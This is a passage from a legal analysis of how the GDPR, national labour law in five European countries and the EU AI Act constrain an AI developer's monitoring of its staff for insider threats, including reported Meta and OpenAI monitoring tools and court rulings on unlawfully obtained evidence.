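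In C-65/23 (2024), according to the National Law Review, an employer moved staff data to a cloud-based management system under a works agreement (a contract between an employer and its works council), and an employee argued that the transfer was unnecessary. The CJEU held that a collective agreement must comply with the whole GDPR, including its rules on necessity and sensitive data, and that national courts must be able to review this fully. Mondaq's *CJEU ruling on works agreements* concludes that such an agreement is not a sufficient legal basis on its own and cannot legalise processing that the GDPR forbids. In 2025 Germany's Federal Labour Court awarded the employee €200 because the employer had sent its parent company more of his data than the agreement allowed.

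So a works council in Munich could agree to an AI developer using behaviour analytics on its whole workforce, and a court could still find the monitoring unlawful. The agreement can still help the employer in the balancing test by setting deletion dates, limiting who opens alerts and banning use of the analytics in performance reviews.

### When California reads Dublin's logs

When an analyst at a parent company in California opens the access log of an engineer employed by its Irish subsidiary in Dublin, that counts as a transfer of personal data to the United States. This holds even if the log never leaves a server in Ireland, because one company has made it available to another outside the EU.

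The subsidiary needs a legal basis for sharing the log, as it did for collecting it, and a contract or arrangement that settles the parent's role. If the parent only follows the subsidiary's instructions, it is a processor, and the subsidiary is responsible for the decisions. If the parent's security team decides what to collect and whom to investigate, the parent is a controller with legal duties of its own. A parent that runs insider threat detection centrally is more likely to be a controller.

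The transfer then needs its own legal tool. The EU–US Data Privacy Framework allows transfers to American companies that have certified that they follow its principles, provided the certification covers staff data. The EU's General Court rejected a challenge to the framework in September 2025, and the challenger appealed. The main alternative is standard contractual clauses, a model contract approved by the European Commission. Since the Court of Justice's *Schrems II* ruling in 2020, a company using those clauses must check whether American surveillance law would undermine them in practice.

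None of these tools makes unlawful monitoring lawful. The Working Party also expected other companies in the group to have only the access necessary for the purpose. A developer could store its Dublin office's logs in Europe, run its detection software there and send only the alerts to California, with codes in place of names. Someone in Dublin would restore a name when an investigation needed it. In a small office, a job title and a shift may still identify one person, and an urgent alert at night in Dublin may need an analyst in California. But most logs never produce an alert worth investigating, and nobody in the United States would see them under this arrangement.

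### Meta's recordings of its American staff

Meta's Model Capability Initiative shows how difficult it is to keep European staff out of an American monitoring system. The programme is for training AI agents, not catching insiders. According to The Next Web (2026), Meta deployed it on US employees' work computers in April to capture keystrokes, mouse clicks and screen contents. ICT Business' *Meta Employee Surveillance Program Raises GDPR Concerns in the EU* reports that the programme covers more than 200 apps and websites.

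Meta told staff and regulators that the programme ran only on US machines and did not monitor European employees. But in a document answering staff questions, it acknowledged that the tool would capture the contents of emails and direct messages sent to US personnel, which could include messages from European colleagues. In late May, Reuters reported, citing internal documents, that the tool was collecting much more European employee data than Meta had publicly acknowledged.

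Kleanthi Sardeli of noyb, a privacy campaign group in Vienna, told Reuters that even limited or indirect capture could breach the GDPR. Staff write to colleagues to do their jobs, and she argued that feeding a chat into an AI model is incompatible with that purpose, as NewsX's *Meta collecting employee computer usage data to train AI* reports. Meta told the Irish Data Protection Commission that neither EU employee data nor recordings of screen content fell within the tool's "primary purpose". The intention Meta describes matters in the balancing test, but the GDPR has no general exemption for data that a company collects incidentally.

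The Irish regulator confirmed in May that Meta had given it this explanation. No formal inquiry or decision on the programme has become public since, so it remains unsettled whether such capture is lawful. In October the campaign group noyb took up the case of other AI workers, filing five complaints in four countries against Scale AI. It alleges that advertising trackers from TikTok, LinkedIn and Facebook ran while freelancers trained AI models on the company's Outlier platform (Rijo, 2026, *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers*).

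An insider threat team in California would face the same problem as Meta. If it scans the mailboxes of American researchers, it also scans what colleagues in London, Paris and Dublin wrote to them. Security is easier to defend as a purpose than AI training, since employees can expect a company to scan messages for malicious files. The European senders still need notice, and a company that promises to exempt them has to filter out their messages before recording. Exempting their devices is not enough, because their messages are also in the American mailboxes.

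### Evidence from unlawful monitoring

An employer that skips these steps may still be able to use what it finds. The Court of Justice ruled on this question on 18 June 2026 in *NTH Haustechnik* (C-484/24), a referral from the Higher Labour Court of Lower Saxony.

A German heating and air-conditioning company ended the employment of its director's wife in 2019, but she kept access to its premises and computers until the couple divorced in 2022. The company then suspected that she had sold its goods on eBay and checked her private account. It said that another employee had found her login details on the company's system. She said that the director had reported her company phone lost, obtained a new SIM card and used it to change her password. The German court thought the company might have gathered the evidence unlawfully and asked whether it could consider the evidence.

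The Court of Justice ruled that neither the GDPR nor the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights prevents a national court from using evidence that a party obtained in breach of data protection and privacy rights. The court's duty to examine the evidence gives it its own legal basis for processing the data, and the right to a fair trial can justify the interference with privacy. ICTRecht notes that this holds even if the party failed to give the required notice. Before disclosing the data to the parties or anyone else, the court must check that the data are limited to what is necessary and, where appropriate, take steps such as removing names.

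The ruling does not oblige every court to admit such evidence, because national law still decides what is admissible. Nor does it excuse the employer's breach of the GDPR. The exception for legal claims in Article 17 only lets an organisation refuse to erase data it needs for a claim, and the CJEU held that it is not a legal basis for collecting data. A developer could therefore win a dismissal case with logs it should never have kept, then have to pay damages to the employee and a fine to the regulator. Some employers will accept those costs when model weights are at stake, so enforcement by regulators matters more than it did before June.

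### The proposal to amend the GDPR

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would amend the GDPR and other digital legislation. The Commission estimates that the changes could save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. Two parts of the original proposal would directly affect staff monitoring.

One proposed change would have narrowed the definition of personal data, so that information would not necessarily be personal just because someone could use it to identify a person. A company might then have argued that coded logs fell outside the GDPR when an analyst in California could not restore the names. Member states rejected that change. *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, by White, reports that their agreed position keeps the existing definition and adds standards on pseudonymisation. The Council of the EU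 announced the position on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026).

The other proposal would give employers more grounds to refuse employees' requests for copies of their data. An employer could argue that the employee wanted evidence for a dispute rather than to exercise data protection rights. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) describes a study for the European Trade Union Institute in which Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec applied the proposals to four past workplace cases. In one, six Uber drivers had used access requests to learn how the company's systems affected their work. They concluded that such workers would find it harder to get similar results. The study comes from a trade union body, and its conclusions are predictions about how courts would apply wording that may still change. But the concern also applies to security monitoring,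 because an engineer whom a tool has wrongly flagged has few other ways to see what it recorded.

Parliament was still discussing the package in mid-November 2026. It has to settle its position before negotiating a final text with the Council, and the existing GDPR applies until the amendments take effect.

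## National rules in Britain, Ireland, France, Germany and Switzerland

A developer with offices in London, Dublin, Paris, Munich and Zurich must find out, for each country, what the law forbids, whom it has to consult, when it may monitor an employee secretly, and whether it can use the results if that employee sues.

### Britain

Britain has no statute devoted to staff monitoring. Employers must comply with the UK GDPR and, when they read messages, with interception law. In October 2023, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) published guidance on monitoring workers. According to Lewis Silkin's *Property watch real estate company fined for excessive surveillance* (2025), the guidance covers video and audio recording, screen captures and productivity monitoring, all of which must be necessary, proportionate and transparent.

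The ICO also expects employers to ask staff or their representatives for their views on monitoring, unless there is a good reason not to. In companies with at least 50 employees, 2% of the workforce, with a minimum of 15 people, can request a formal arrangement for information and consultation. Employers may still go ahead with the monitoring if staff object.

The ICO applied the necessity test in its February 2024 order against Serco Leisure. Serco and the trusts it worked with had used facial recognition and fingerprint scans to check the attendance of more than 2,000 workers at 38 leisure centres. The ICO ordered them to stop and to destroy the biometric data that they had no legal duty to keep. Serco had not shown why ID cards or fobs would be inadequate, and it had not offered staff a real alternative. An AI developer could make a better case for a fingerprint lock on the room that holds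 its model weights, because a colleague can borrow a card, as Linwei Ding's intern did. Fingerprint readers at the front door of an office would be much harder to defend.

Interception law affects data loss prevention software more than access logs, because it protects the content of messages. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, reading an email is interception whether the email is in transit through a company network or stored on it. Regulations from 2018 let businesses do this for listed purposes, such as detecting crime or unauthorised use of their systems. The business must first make all reasonable efforts to tell users that it may intercept their messages. A company that controls its own network does not commit a crime if it skips this step, but the sender or recipient can sue it. The notice can be general, so a developer that has told all users that it scans outgoing email need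 not warn a particular suspect.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 gave British employers a legal basis for processing personal data that EU law does not offer. Since February 2026, an organisation that processes data for a "recognised legitimate interest" no longer has to weigh that interest against the rights of the people concerned. These interests include protecting national security and detecting, investigating or preventing crime. The processing must still be necessary, and sensitive data still need a further justification.

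How much the new basis helps a developer depends on whether the conduct it fears is a crime. Copying confidential information is not theft in English law, because the courts do not treat information as property. But unauthorised access to a computer is an offence, and the National Security Act 2023 makes it an offence to obtain trade secrets for a foreign power. A developer could therefore rely on the new basis when it suspects an employee of copying weights for a foreign state. A researcher who takes ideas to a rival may only have broken a contract, in which case the developer would have to use the ordinary balancing test. Routine security monitoring also needs that test, because Parliament listed network security separately, as an example of an ordinary legitimate interest.

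An employer could argue that scoring every employee helps to prevent crime, but the necessity requirement is the main obstacle. Software that raises hundreds of false alarms for every thief is hard to call necessary when a developer could restrict access to the weights instead.

In Britain, the ICO accepts covert monitoring only in exceptional circumstances, such as suspected crime or gross misconduct where telling staff would defeat the purpose. It expects employers to get authorisation from senior managers, carry out an impact assessment beforehand, set a short time limit and give only a few people access to the results. It also tells employers not to capture communications that workers would reasonably consider private, such as personal emails.

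British courts rarely exclude evidence because someone gathered it improperly. In *Jones v University of Warwick* (2003), an agent for the defendant's insurer tricked her way into an injured woman's home and filmed her. The Court of Appeal admitted the film but penalised the defendant in costs. Employment tribunals are similarly flexible. In *City and County of Swansea v Gayle* (2013), a council secretly filmed an employee at a sports centre when he claimed to be working, and the appeal tribunal held that the filming did not make his dismissal unfair. He was in a public place on his employer's time, so the case would give less support to an employer relying on film from a private office or a transcript of someone's chats.

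Since June 2026, the 2025 Act has also given people a statutory right to complain to the organisation that holds their data (Mondaq, 2026). The organisation must acknowledge the complaint within 30 days. An engineer wrongly flagged by software can use this right without going to a tribunal.

### Ireland

Irish employers are subject to the GDPR, the Data Protection Act 2018 and guidance from the Data Protection Commission (DPC). Ireland has no separate code on monitoring staff. The DPC tells employers to carry out a balancing test, explain the monitoring clearly and avoid constant surveillance. Employees in companies with at least 50 staff can request information and consultation arrangements under a 2006 act. As in Britain, neither employees nor their representatives can block a monitoring tool.

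The DPC considers covert surveillance generally unlawful. It makes a narrow exception, case by case, for preventing, detecting or investigating criminal offences, and expects the employer to involve the police or intend to do so. The surveillance should be focused and short. This is narrower than the British approach, since an Irish employer cannot easily justify secret monitoring over misconduct that it does not plan to report. A developer that suspects an engineer in Dublin of selling code could meet the condition, but one that wants to find out who has been talking to a competitor's recruiter probably could not.

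Irish courts are strict about reusing data, as *Doolin v Data Protection Commissioner* (2022) shows. In 2015 staff at a Dublin hospice found threatening graffiti in a staff room, and the hospice checked footage from a nearby camera to identify the writer. The footage showed an employee, Cormac Doolin, entering the room for unauthorised breaks, and the hospice disciplined him for them. Under the hospice's policy, the cameras were for security. The Court of Appeal held that the hospice had used the data for a different, incompatible purpose.

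The hospice argued that the breaks were a security matter, and the regulator initially accepted something close to this. A security team at an AI developer could make the same mistake. For example, it might open badge records to investigate a missing laptop and notice that a researcher leaves at three every Friday. Under the reasoning in *Doolin*, the team could not pass this on to the researcher's manager as grounds for discipline unless the developer had told staff beforehand that it used badge records for discipline and could justify that use.

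*Doolin* did not decide whether a tribunal hearing a dismissal case must ignore evidence that an employer used in breach of data protection law. Irish law has no fixed rule excluding such evidence from employment disputes, and adjudicators consider whether the employer acted fairly overall. The breach counts against the employer but does not settle the outcome.

The DPC applies the same rules to the Irish subsidiary of an American group as to any other employer, but the subsidiary must also justify sending staff data to its parent. The DPC has not published a decision on Meta's recording programme, so it is unclear how strictly the regulator treats an American parent's monitoring of Irish staff.

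The closest guide on remote access to employee data is a decision about customer data. In May 2025 the Irish Data Protection Commission fined TikTok €530 million, mainly because the company had let employees in China open European users' data remotely without verifying that it would have equivalent protection there. Storing the data elsewhere was no defence. The same reasoning covers a security analyst in California who opens European employees' data, although the EU–US Data Privacy Framework makes a transfer to an American parent easier to justify.

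### France

French employers must follow general principles in the Labour Code as well as the GDPR, which the national regulator enforces with fines. Under Article L1221-1 of the Code, an employer may restrict staff rights and freedoms only where the nature of the work justifies it and the restriction is proportionate to the aim. Under Article L1222-4, an employer may not collect personal information about an employee through a device that it has not told the employee about.

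Companies in France with at least 50 employees must also consult the works council, called the *comité social et économique*, before deciding to introduce staff monitoring. The employer may reject the council's opinion. In February 2025, however, a court in Nanterre suspended a company's new AI tools until it had finished consulting its council, even though the company called the rollout a pilot. A developer that tests behaviour analytics on its Paris staff before the consultation ends therefore risks a similar suspension.

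France's data protection authority, the CNIL, fined a real estate company €40,000 on 19 December 2024, a small fine because the company was small. The CNIL inspected the company after several complaints and found software that detected inactivity through mouse movements, according to PILA's *French supervisory body fines real estate company for excessive employee monitoring* (2025). Arthur Cox's *Employee monitoring at work* (2025) reports that the company used the software on some employees' computers from September 2021 to October 2022. The company also took regular screenshots and recorded video and sound in the office to prevent theft. The CNIL rejected remote work as a justification for permanent surveillance, according to Botchorichvili's *France*.

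Amazon's French logistics arm received a much larger fine of €32 million in December 2023, over data from the handheld scanners that warehouse workers use. The CNIL objected to several indicators and to how much detail Amazon kept, saying the company did not need every statistic from the past month to plan work or appraise staff, according to the EDPB's *Employee monitoring*. On appeal, the Council of State, France's highest administrative court, cut the fine to €15 million on 23 December 2025, according to PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32M to €15M over warehouse monitoring*.

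The court accepted three indicators that the CNIL had condemned, emphasising how little each recorded. One recorded a scan made less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one, which could reveal a storage error. Another recorded a scanner that had been idle for more than ten consecutive minutes, and the third covered idle time just before and after breaks. But the court held that storing all the quality and productivity indicators for 31 days was unlawful because Amazon had not shown why it needed each one for so long. It called this "serious negligence".

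A developer could use the Amazon ruling to defend an alert triggered only when an account copies more than a set amount of data. Behaviour analytics is harder to defend under the ruling because it must store a long record of everyone's ordinary activity to detect unusual behaviour. Thirty-one days was too long to keep Amazon's productivity figures, but security logs have a different purpose, and Google needed records more than six months old to discover Ding's uploads. A developer in Paris could probably justify keeping transfer logs for that long if it does not apply the same period to everything else it collects.

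The CNIL, France's data protection authority, accepts that an employer may hide cameras temporarily in exceptional circumstances if it first analyses whether the plan complies with the GDPR. The employer therefore has to write down its reasons before installing them. In 2023, after a rise in thefts, the Paris department store Samaritaine hid cameras disguised as smoke detectors in two storerooms, and staff discovered them within weeks. The CNIL fined the store €100,000 in September 2025. The store could not demonstrate that the system was temporary and proportionate, according to Flichy Grangé's *The French Data Privacy Authority (CNIL) imposes a 100 000€ fine* (2025). It had also recorded employees' conversations, and had neither carried out an impact assessment nor consulted its data protection officer, as datenschutz notizen's *CNIL fines Samaritaine €100,000 for hidden cameras* reports.

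French civil courts refused to hear evidence that a party had obtained by trickery until 22 December 2023, when the Court of Cassation, the highest court for civil and employment disputes, ruled that judges may no longer exclude it automatically. In that case, an employer had secretly recorded meetings with a salesman and dismissed him over what he said. Judges must now weigh the employee's privacy against the employer's right to prove its case, and may admit the evidence only if it is indispensable and the intrusion is strictly proportionate to the aim.

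The court had already taken this approach to data that were merely unlawful. In a 2020 case, Agence France-Presse had used log files and an internet address to trace emails sent under false identities back to one of its employees, without declaring the logging to the CNIL as the law then required. The court ruled that the logs were unlawful evidence but that judges still had to weigh whether to admit them.

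A dismissal can still fail after a court admits the employer's evidence. In a companion case decided the same day in 2023, an employee's temporary replacement had found a private Facebook conversation that the employee had left open on his work computer. The court ruled that a private conversation does not justify disciplinary dismissal unless the employee has breached a duty under the contract. Passing model weights to a rival would clearly breach such a duty, but complaining to a friend about the chief executive usually would not.

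### Germany

German employees have the strongest collective say over monitoring. Under section 87(1) no. 6 of the Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the works council's agreement to introduce or use technical devices designed to monitor staff behaviour or performance. The courts read "designed" to cover any device objectively capable of monitoring, whatever the employer intends (Hornung and Lurtz, 2018). In *Mitbestimmung bei Einrichtung und Betrieb einer Facebookseite* (2016), the Federal Labour Court (Bundesarbeitsgericht) applied the rule to a company's Facebook page because visitors could post comments there about employees. The employers' association Südwesttextil concedes in *KI in der Arbeitswelt* (2025) that the rule covers AI systems even where monitoring is only theoretically possible.

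Access logs, endpoint detection and data loss prevention software all meet this test easily. If the employer and works council cannot agree, a conciliation board with a neutral chair decides, so the works council can delay a system and bargain over it but cannot always stop it. The law firm Taylor Wessing says an employer that goes ahead alone may face an injunction even if it complies with the GDPR. An American parent cannot avoid the rule by imposing a worldwide policy, since the Federal Labour Court held in 2008 that Honeywell's German works council kept its rights over parts of the group's code of conduct. The employer needs agreement only where staff have elected a works council, which they can do in any workplace with at least five permanent employees.

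A works council cannot sign away employees' privacy. The Bundesarbeitsgericht's *1 ABR 46/15* (2017) concerned a works agreement that let an employer record, store and analyse employees' individual work steps throughout the working day. The court called this a serious intrusion that the employer's interests did not justify. The employer wanted to compare workloads, which is a weaker reason than stopping theft, but behaviour analytics also records individual steps all day. The ruling came more than seven years before the Court of Justice limited what works agreements can authorise.

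Section 26 of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act allows an employer to process an employee's data to detect a crime only if documented facts give reason to suspect that person of having committed one at work. The processing must also be necessary and proportionate to the suspicion. Stealing trade secrets is a crime in Germany, so an AI developer that investigates an engineer over copied weights has to write down the facts behind its suspicion before it starts searching the engineer's records. A high anomaly score alone would be weak grounds for suspicion, because most people flagged by such scores are innocent.

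The Federal Labour Court (Bundesarbeitsgericht) has extended the idea to serious misconduct that is not criminal. Its *Außerordentliche Kündigung* (2017) allows an employer to monitor someone secretly to investigate a concrete, fact-based suspicion of a serious breach of duty. The case concerned a detective hired to find out whether an employee on sick leave was working elsewhere. Open monitoring can be lawful without any suspicion. Lecture slides from the Universität Göttingen summarise a 2019 ruling that allows it for preventing misconduct, as long as it follows abstract criteria and does not single anyone out. A rule that sends every large transfer from the weight store to an analyst would fit that description.

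In April 2015 an IT company told its staff that it would log their internet traffic and their use of its systems. It then installed software on a web developer's computer that recorded every keystroke and regularly took screenshots. The company dismissed him after he admitted to some private programming and to handling emails for his father's business. In July 2017, according to *Überwachung mittels Keylogger* (2017), the court held that the company could not use such software without a concrete suspicion of a crime or other serious breach by that employee. It refused to consider the recordings and ruled the dismissal invalid.

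According to *Bundesarbeitsgericht* (2017), a press release from Baden-Württemberg's data protection commissioner (LfDI), Germany's Federal Labour Court treated a company's keylogger as covert even though the company had announced logging. A vague notice therefore gives little protection to an employer whose monitoring is much more intrusive than staff would expect. Schreiner (2018) concludes in *Evidence from long-term keylogger surveillance cannot be used in a dismissal lawsuit* that employers who rely on constant surveillance must expect a weak legal position.

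The Bundesarbeitsgericht took a different view of open monitoring in *Offene Videoüberwachung* (2023). A foundry suspected a team spokesman of claiming pay for a Saturday overtime shift that he had not worked. He had entered through a gate with his badge. After an anonymous tip, the company checked footage from a clearly marked camera, which it said showed him leaving before the shift began. It dismissed him 16 months after the shift. The lower courts refused to consider the footage because they thought the company had broken data protection law.

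The Federal Labour Court sent the case back and told the lower court to consider the footage, whether or not the recording was fully lawful. It reasoned that someone who deliberately cheats an employer in front of a visible camera does not deserve protection from the consequences. Courts must exclude evidence only when the employee's fundamental rights absolutely require it, which generally means a serious violation that damages and fines could not adequately punish. The court also held that a works agreement cannot ban evidence from a trial. A judge could therefore consider access logs in a dismissal case even if a works council in Munich had negotiated a clause against using them.

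These two rulings give an AI developer a strong incentive to monitor openly. If staff know that access to the model weights is logged, the developer can probably use the log in court despite a mistake such as keeping entries too long. A secret recording made without documented suspicion is likely to be useless as evidence. The Court of Justice's decision in *NTH Haustechnik* does not change this, because it left the admission of evidence to national law and the German rule rests on the constitution.

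An employer that wins a dispute over evidence from monitoring can still lose money because of that monitoring. In *8 AZR 225/23* (Bundesarbeitsgericht, 2024), a company had already tried and failed twice to dismiss a salesman when he reported an injury and sent in medical certificates. The company suspected he was faking and had detectives watch him for about a week. They noted that he dragged his left leg and later carried a car battery without much effort.

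The court held that a description of someone's visible state of health, including the way he walks, is health data. The report contained such data, so the whole observation had to meet the stricter conditions for sensitive data. It failed them because the company had no well-founded doubt about the certificates. The employee had asked for at least €25,000 and received €1,500. That sum would not deter a company worth billions, but the reasoning also applies to an investigator who records a suspect's visible state of health from camera footage, or hospital appointments from the suspect's calendar.

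Germany has planned a dedicated employee data law for years. Two ministries prepared a draft in October 2024 with more detailed rules on monitoring, but the governing coalition collapsed a month later. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Surveillance of employees* notes that legislators had not enacted the draft, and Südwesttextil still treated section 26 as the governing rule in November 2025. That section's general clause on staff data is in doubt, because its wording is almost the same as that of the state provision in the Court of Justice's 2023 ruling on teachers in Hesse. The section's rule on documented suspicion is more specific and more likely to survive.

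### Switzerland

Article 26 of Ordinance 3 to the Swiss Labour Act, a health and safety rule, bans systems meant to monitor staff behaviour. The second part of the article requires employers who need monitoring systems for another reason to design and position them so that they do not harm employees' health or freedom of movement.

Whether the ban in Switzerland's Article 26 applies depends on the system's purpose. A log of who opens the model weights protects an asset, so it falls under the second part of the article, even though it incidentally records what engineers did and when. Software that scores how each employee works is much closer to the ban. The developer would say its purpose is to catch thieves, not to supervise staff, but the software looks for thieves by analysing staff behaviour, and no Swiss court has settled how Article 26 applies to it.

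The Swiss Federal Supreme Court has also read the ban in Article 26 less strictly than its wording suggests. In a 2009 case about a jewellery shop that had secretly filmed its cash room, it held that the ban covers only monitoring that could harm staff's health or wellbeing. The camera did not break the ban because employees were in the room only briefly. A developer could use the same reasoning for a camera over the door of a server room, but not for one pointed at researchers' desks.

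Swiss employers also have to comply with the Code of Obligations, which allows them to process staff data only if the data concern a person's suitability for the job or are needed to carry out the contract. Wilful breaches of some duties under the Data Protection Act, such as the duty to inform people that their data are being collected, can lead to fines of up to 250,000 francs. The fine normally falls on the responsible individual, who could be a head of security, rather than on the company. Staff representatives have a right to be informed and consulted about health protection, which includes monitoring systems, but they have no veto.

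The leading Swiss case on covert monitoring dates from January 2013. A public civil defence organisation in the canton of Ticino suspected an employee of using his computer for private purposes during working hours and secretly installed spyware on it. For about three months, the spyware recorded the websites he visited and took regular screenshots, including of private emails. The organisation then dismissed him without notice. The Federal Supreme Court held that the spyware was unlawful and disproportionate, because the employer could have blocked websites or examined its existing logs. The court also refused to let the employer use the results.

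The Swiss regulator recommends that employers analyse logs in stages, looking first at anonymous totals, then at coded samples, and attaching a name only when they have found signs of abuse. An AI developer could check transfers out of its network in the same order and identify only the people behind unexplained transfers.

The 2013 case involved a public employer and a man suspected of wasting time. Private employers in Zurich would argue under the Civil Procedure Code, which lets a court use unlawfully obtained evidence only if the interest in finding the truth outweighs the breach. That interest would be far stronger in a case about a stolen frontier model than it was in the case about private browsing. But an employer cannot know before going to court whether the judge will accept the evidence, so it would be unwise to build a case on secret recordings.

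### The five countries compared

The works council column assumes that staff have elected one.

| Country | Main limits on monitoring | Who must be consulted or agree | Covert monitoring | Unlawfully obtained evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | UK GDPR; interception law for message content | Staff consultation expected, no veto | Exceptionally, for suspected crime or gross misconduct | Usually admitted |
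| Ireland | GDPR; strict limits on reusing security data | Consultation on request, no veto | Generally unlawful, with an exception for criminal offences that the employer means to report | No fixed rule; fairness decides |
| France | Labour Code rules on proportionality and notice; GDPR fines | Works council must be consulted; its opinion does not bind | Hidden cameras only temporarily, with reasons recorded beforehand | Admitted if indispensable and strictly proportionate |
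| Germany | Section 26 rule on documented suspicion; GDPR | Works council must agree, or a conciliation board decides | Only on concrete, fact-based suspicion of a crime or serious breach | Open recordings of deliberate misconduct usually admitted; covert recordings without suspicion excluded |
| Switzerland | Ban on systems meant to monitor behaviour; others must respect health | Staff representatives consulted, no veto | Spyware ruled out in 2013; a hidden camera in a cash room allowed in 2009 | Only if the interest in the truth outweighs the breach |

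## AI tools that search staff messages for leaks, and the protection of whistleblowers

Most national rules on secret or intrusive monitoring are written for cases where the employer already suspects somebody. OpenAI reportedly has a tool that takes a news article and produces a list of its possible sources.

### What OpenAI's tool reportedly does

In February 2026, The Information, an American technology news site, reported that OpenAI's security staff use a custom version of ChatGPT to find leakers. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, they give it the text of an article about the company, and it can read internal documents, employees' emails and their messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The tool finds files or chat channels that contain the published information and shows who had access to them. Palazzolo writes in the original report,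 *To catch leakers, OpenAI security staff use a custom ChatGPT*, that the tool compares articles with access logs.

The whole account comes from one unnamed person. It is unclear whether the tool has ever caught anyone or how this version of ChatGPT differs from others. The Decoder suggests that it may build on an AI agent that OpenAI's engineers had recently presented. That agent lets staff analyse company data in plain language and draws on Slack messages and Google Docs.

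It is also not publicly known whether the tool reads the messages of staff in London, Dublin, Paris or Munich. Even if it skips their accounts, it could still read the messages they sent to American colleagues. Meta's recording programme ran into the same problem.

OpenAI was looking for leakers well before this. MSPoweruser's *OpenAI now hires investigators to crack down on leakers from inside* describes a job advertisement, apparently from early 2024, for someone to run discreet investigations with the legal and personnel departments and use behaviour analytics.

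### Why it differs from an access log

Suppose a newspaper reports that an AI developer released a model without finishing a safety test that the law requires. The developer could check the access log for the unfinished test report and find that 40 people opened it in the month before the story ran. This check covers only one file and does not involve reading anyone's messages.

A tool like OpenAI's would also search everyone's messages for the same information. It might return an engineer's message telling a friend that the release was illegal, a manager's message telling her to drop the subject, and her email asking a lawyer about her rights. This changes the legal position in several ways.

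An AI tool that searches staff messages reads their content, and the European Court of Human Rights requires weightier reasons for monitoring content than for recording traffic data, such as who messaged whom and when. A search of every mailbox will also inevitably include sensitive data, such as an employee's illness or union membership.

Searching all staff messages after a leak to the press also covers employees whom nobody suspects. A news article about a leak shows that somebody talked but usually not who, so it rarely supplies the documented suspicion of a particular person that German law requires. The supermarket in *López Ribalda v. Spain* also filmed employees it did not individually suspect, but only at the tills and for ten days, whereas a company's Slack archive covers years of conversation on many subjects.

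Finally, the tool may identify someone the law protects. The engineer may have reported the missing test to her employer or a regulator before the article appeared. If the tool can read the mailbox that receives such reports, it may show her name to a security team that has no right to know it. An access log can expose her too, but only as one of 40 people who opened a file, while her messages also show what she thought about it.

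The tool's results are also weak evidence of who the source was. Suppose one of 200 people who knew what the article revealed told the reporter. If the tool narrows the list to ten people and the source is among them half the time, each person on the list has on average a 5% chance of being the source. The tool may miss a source who heard the news at lunch and wrote nothing down, and it will probably flag a colleague who complained openly on Slack.

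### What the AI Act requires at work

The EU's AI Act adds rules for AI used at work to those in the GDPR, which still apply. It covers companies outside the EU if they use an AI system's output in the EU, so it would probably apply to a security team in California that disciplined an engineer in Dublin based on an AI search of staff messages. It offers little protection to staff in London or Zurich, which are outside the EU.

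The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 limit the AI Act's ban on inferring employees' emotions to systems that use biometric data, such as faces, voices or typing rhythm. The ban therefore does not cover software that looks for anger in the wording of an email, and probably does not cover a leak-search tool that reads only text. The guidelines also limit the ban's safety exception to protecting life and health, so a developer could not rely on it to scan faces for nervousness to identify people who might steal its model weights. Breaking the ban can bring a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

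A second set of rules applies to "high-risk" systems. These include AI intended for decisions on promotion or dismissal, and AI intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour. The provider (whoever develops the system) must manage its risks, test its accuracy and document how it works. The employer must tell the affected workers and their representatives before using the system, assign competent people to oversee it, and keep its logs for at least six months. A developer that builds a tool for its own use has the duties of both provider and employer.

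These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on inferring emotions at work | 2 February 2025 |
| Whistleblower protection for reports of AI Act breaches | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk duties for workplace systems, including telling workers | 2 December 2027 |
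| High-risk duties for workplace systems already in service on that date | Only after a significant change in design |

The last row could exempt a tool that a developer is already using in the EU. But AI developers replace their models every few months, and putting a new model into a leak-search tool might count as a significant change. The GDPR already requires employers to tell staff about monitoring, so the later date does not let them use such a tool in secret until then.

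### Whether these tools count as high-risk

Behaviour analytics software very probably fits the EU AI Act's description of systems that monitor and evaluate workers, because it scores each employee's conduct. A developer could reply that its software protects a network and does not manage staff. That is a reasonable argument for a tool that looks for hacked accounts, but a poor one for a tool meant to find disloyal employees.

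The Act exempts some listed systems that pose no significant risk, including those that only do a narrow procedural task or prepare for a human assessment. The exemption does not cover systems that profile people, which under the GDPR means automatically evaluating aspects of a person such as reliability or behaviour. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) says this limit is particularly relevant to monitoring tools that score behaviour.

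It is less clear whether the leak-search tool is high-risk. If it only returned documents that match an article, the developer could call it a search engine that does preparatory work for human investigators. Once it adds names and suggests who the source might be, it is assessing the conduct of identified people in an inquiry that may end in dismissal. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, suggest that it would be high-risk. Their examples cover tools that monitor behaviour or affect dismissal, according to DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*.

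Leaving the final decision to a person does not take a system out of the AI Act's high-risk class. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* explains that human involvement matters only as a sign that the system's own task is narrow or preparatory. Producing a list of suspects is probably more than that, because the list determines whose messages investigators read next. Software that only follows rules written by people, such as a fixed rule that raises an alert when an unapproved account opens the model weights, is not an AI system under the Act.

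The developer's choice of model also determines which regulator supervises the tool. Under the 2026 amendments, the Commission's AI Office alone supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, including how the company uses them on its staff. The AI Office, which can inspect offices and demand documents, would therefore supervise OpenAI's tool, while national data protection authorities would still enforce the GDPR. A national authority would normally supervise behaviour analytics bought from another company.

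### Decisions that a machine makes alone

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them, as dismissal and suspension do. The exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by legislation or based on the person's explicit consent. None of these exceptions suits an employer acting on the results of a leak search.

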